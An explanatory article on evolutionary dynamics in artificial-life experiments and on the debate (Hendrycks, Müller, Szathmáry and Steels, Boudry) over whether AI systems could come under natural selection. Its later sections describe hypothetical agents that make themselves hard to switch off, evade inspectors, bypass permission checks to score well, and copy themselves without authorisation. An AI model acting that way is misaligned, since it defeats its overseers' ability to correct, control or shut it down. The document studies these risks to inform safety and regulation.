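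Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs on a 512 × 512 grid, 16 on a 256 × 256 grid and 64 on a 128 × 128 grid, so each set had the same total area and number of starting agents. All the large worlds developed mining, as did 15 of the 16 medium ones, but the small worlds did so unreliably and many died out. The researchers conclude that a world's size changes its ecology.

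The comparison rules out simple averaging, but a large world also has more chances to discover mining. It has room for 16 small worlds, and if each of those had a 30% chance of discovering mining, at least one would do so 99.7% of the time. In a connected world, the discoverers can then spread into areas where everyone else has died. Running 16 small worlds with occasional migration between them would test whether size has any further effect.

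#### Sight and predation

In another set of experiments, all agents lived in an ocean and could attack, but only some populations could see the cells around them. The figures are averages over four runs on the 512 × 512 grid:

| | With sight (7 × 7 cells) | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
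| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Agents that could see wandered less, ate more and had a population more than twice as large, which is good evidence that they used sight to find food. The evidence for hunting skill is weaker. One attack kills every agent in a 3 × 3 area, so agents packed into a corner can kill without aiming, and blind agents sometimes formed such clusters. On the 128 × 128 grid, blind agents averaged more kills per attack than sighted ones.

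#### Complex behaviour or reusable abstraction?

These experiments show complex behaviour, but they don't show that any part of it is reusable. Compass agents also evolved mining in other terrains: in all four runs on an island, all four on an isthmus, three of four beside a channel and two of four around a lake. But every run began with new random networks, so none tested whether miners from one terrain would do well in another. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that islands and isthmuses were easier because walking straight east or west there always leads back to water. A lineage could therefore succeed with a rule as narrow as "when thirsty, go west", which would fail on one side of a lake. A simple transfer test would be to move evolved miners from the beach to the lake and compare them with random networks.

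The published averages also don't show whether lineages specialise. The same agents may both forage and attack, or some lineages may forage while others attack. Researchers would have to track individual lineages to find out.

### Could AI systems come under such selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces could shape AI systems too. The argument has three premises. AI systems vary, later systems retain traits of earlier ones, and some traits lead to more copies than others. A standard formula from evolutionary biology combines them. Let $z$ be a trait, $w$ the number of copies a system leaves, and $h$ the share of a difference in the trait that copies inherit. The average trait then changes in one generation by

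$$\Delta \bar z = h\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

If systems don't vary, if copies inherit nothing, or if copying doesn't depend on the trait, the change is zero.

The premises do not determine whether a trait becomes more or less common. Suppose 10% of AI agents make themselves hard to switch off, and all their copies inherit this trait. If these agents leave an average of 1.5 copies each while the others leave one, their share rises to 14.3% in a generation. If operators notice and dislike the trait, and these agents leave an average of only 0.5 copies each, their share falls to 5.3%. Hendrycks therefore also needs to claim that competition among developers rewards selfish systems. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything.

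In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They claim that selfish replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports the claim about parasitism. They also warn that current methods, such as evolutionary search over prompts and agents that deploy themselves, are pushing AI towards open-ended evolution.

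#### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to the breeding of domestic animals because people with foresight choose what to keep. If developers and customers want obedient systems, even fierce competition between companies need not favour selfish AIs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

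Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that the comparison with animals is reassuring. People control animals largely because people are cleverer, and breeders selected for traits that did not affect this control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a fair point against the idea that ability by itself creates a desire for power. But a chess program only outputs moves, so it cannot influence who copies it, however well it plays, whereas an agent that can run commands on a computer might be able to.

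The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that selection by so many users is more like ecology than breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of independent farmers bred crops and dogs, and that a criminal who selects an AI for hacking is still a breeder. He is right that humans are making the choice, but his example also shows that human control of breeding does not guarantee a safe result.

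### Who decides which systems are copied, and by what evidence?

At present, people mostly decide what evolves. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry replies that its agents produced offspring largely because of their scores on benchmarks that people had chosen. None of the agents reproduced on its own. The evidence favours Boudry on this point.

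The evidence people use to decide is a weaker point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 uses. If the system passes and people then use it a million times, they can expect about 100 failures.

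Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that animal breeders also judged by outward traits, and for millennia knew nothing about genetics. This shows that selecting by outward traits can work, but not that it works when a trait affects the evidence the breeder relies on. Charles Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample. He chose which mutants to remove, but the organisms evolved to stop replicating during his test.

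Inspection can also favour agents that escape detection, just as it can favour scorer exploits that escape detection. In the example of agents that are hard to switch off, suppose those that inspectors miss still leave an average of 1.5 copies each. The trait then spreads whenever inspectors catch and delete fewer than a third of the agents that have it.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a hypothetical case in which a similar process could begin without any agent trying to escape. A coding agent finds a way around a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task and stores the trick as a reusable skill. A later model trained on its work may inherit the trick. This requires only an evaluator that overlooks permission violations. Gong and colleagues recommend running security checks when the evaluator selects updates,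 so that such a skill would not be passed on.

In an ecosystem scenario, systems would have to spread without anyone choosing to copy them, so bad evidence alone would not be enough. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. For natural selection to follow, the copies would also have to survive and meet Hendrycks's three premises. These studies make the scenario more plausible, but don't show that it has started.

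If it did start, incomplete attempts to remove the systems would select for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. Suppose each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a resistant kind, and the survivors multiply between clean-ups. A resistant kind that begins as one copy in a thousand would make up half the population after three rounds. Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses haven't overwhelmed their defenders. He acknowledges that the large animals humans hunted to extinction are an exception, but attributes this to an extreme difference in intelligence. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the feral ones.

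Boudry nevertheless supports Müller and colleagues' proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree more about how urgent the danger is and how much weight to give the worst case. Müller and colleagues want regulation before the risk becomes obvious, while Boudry objects that their precautionary principle ignores the benefits people would lose.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. A regulator could start by measuring the share of an agent's copies that no person approved. It could then check whether those copies inherit changes in behaviour and whether those changes affect how many further copies they make.
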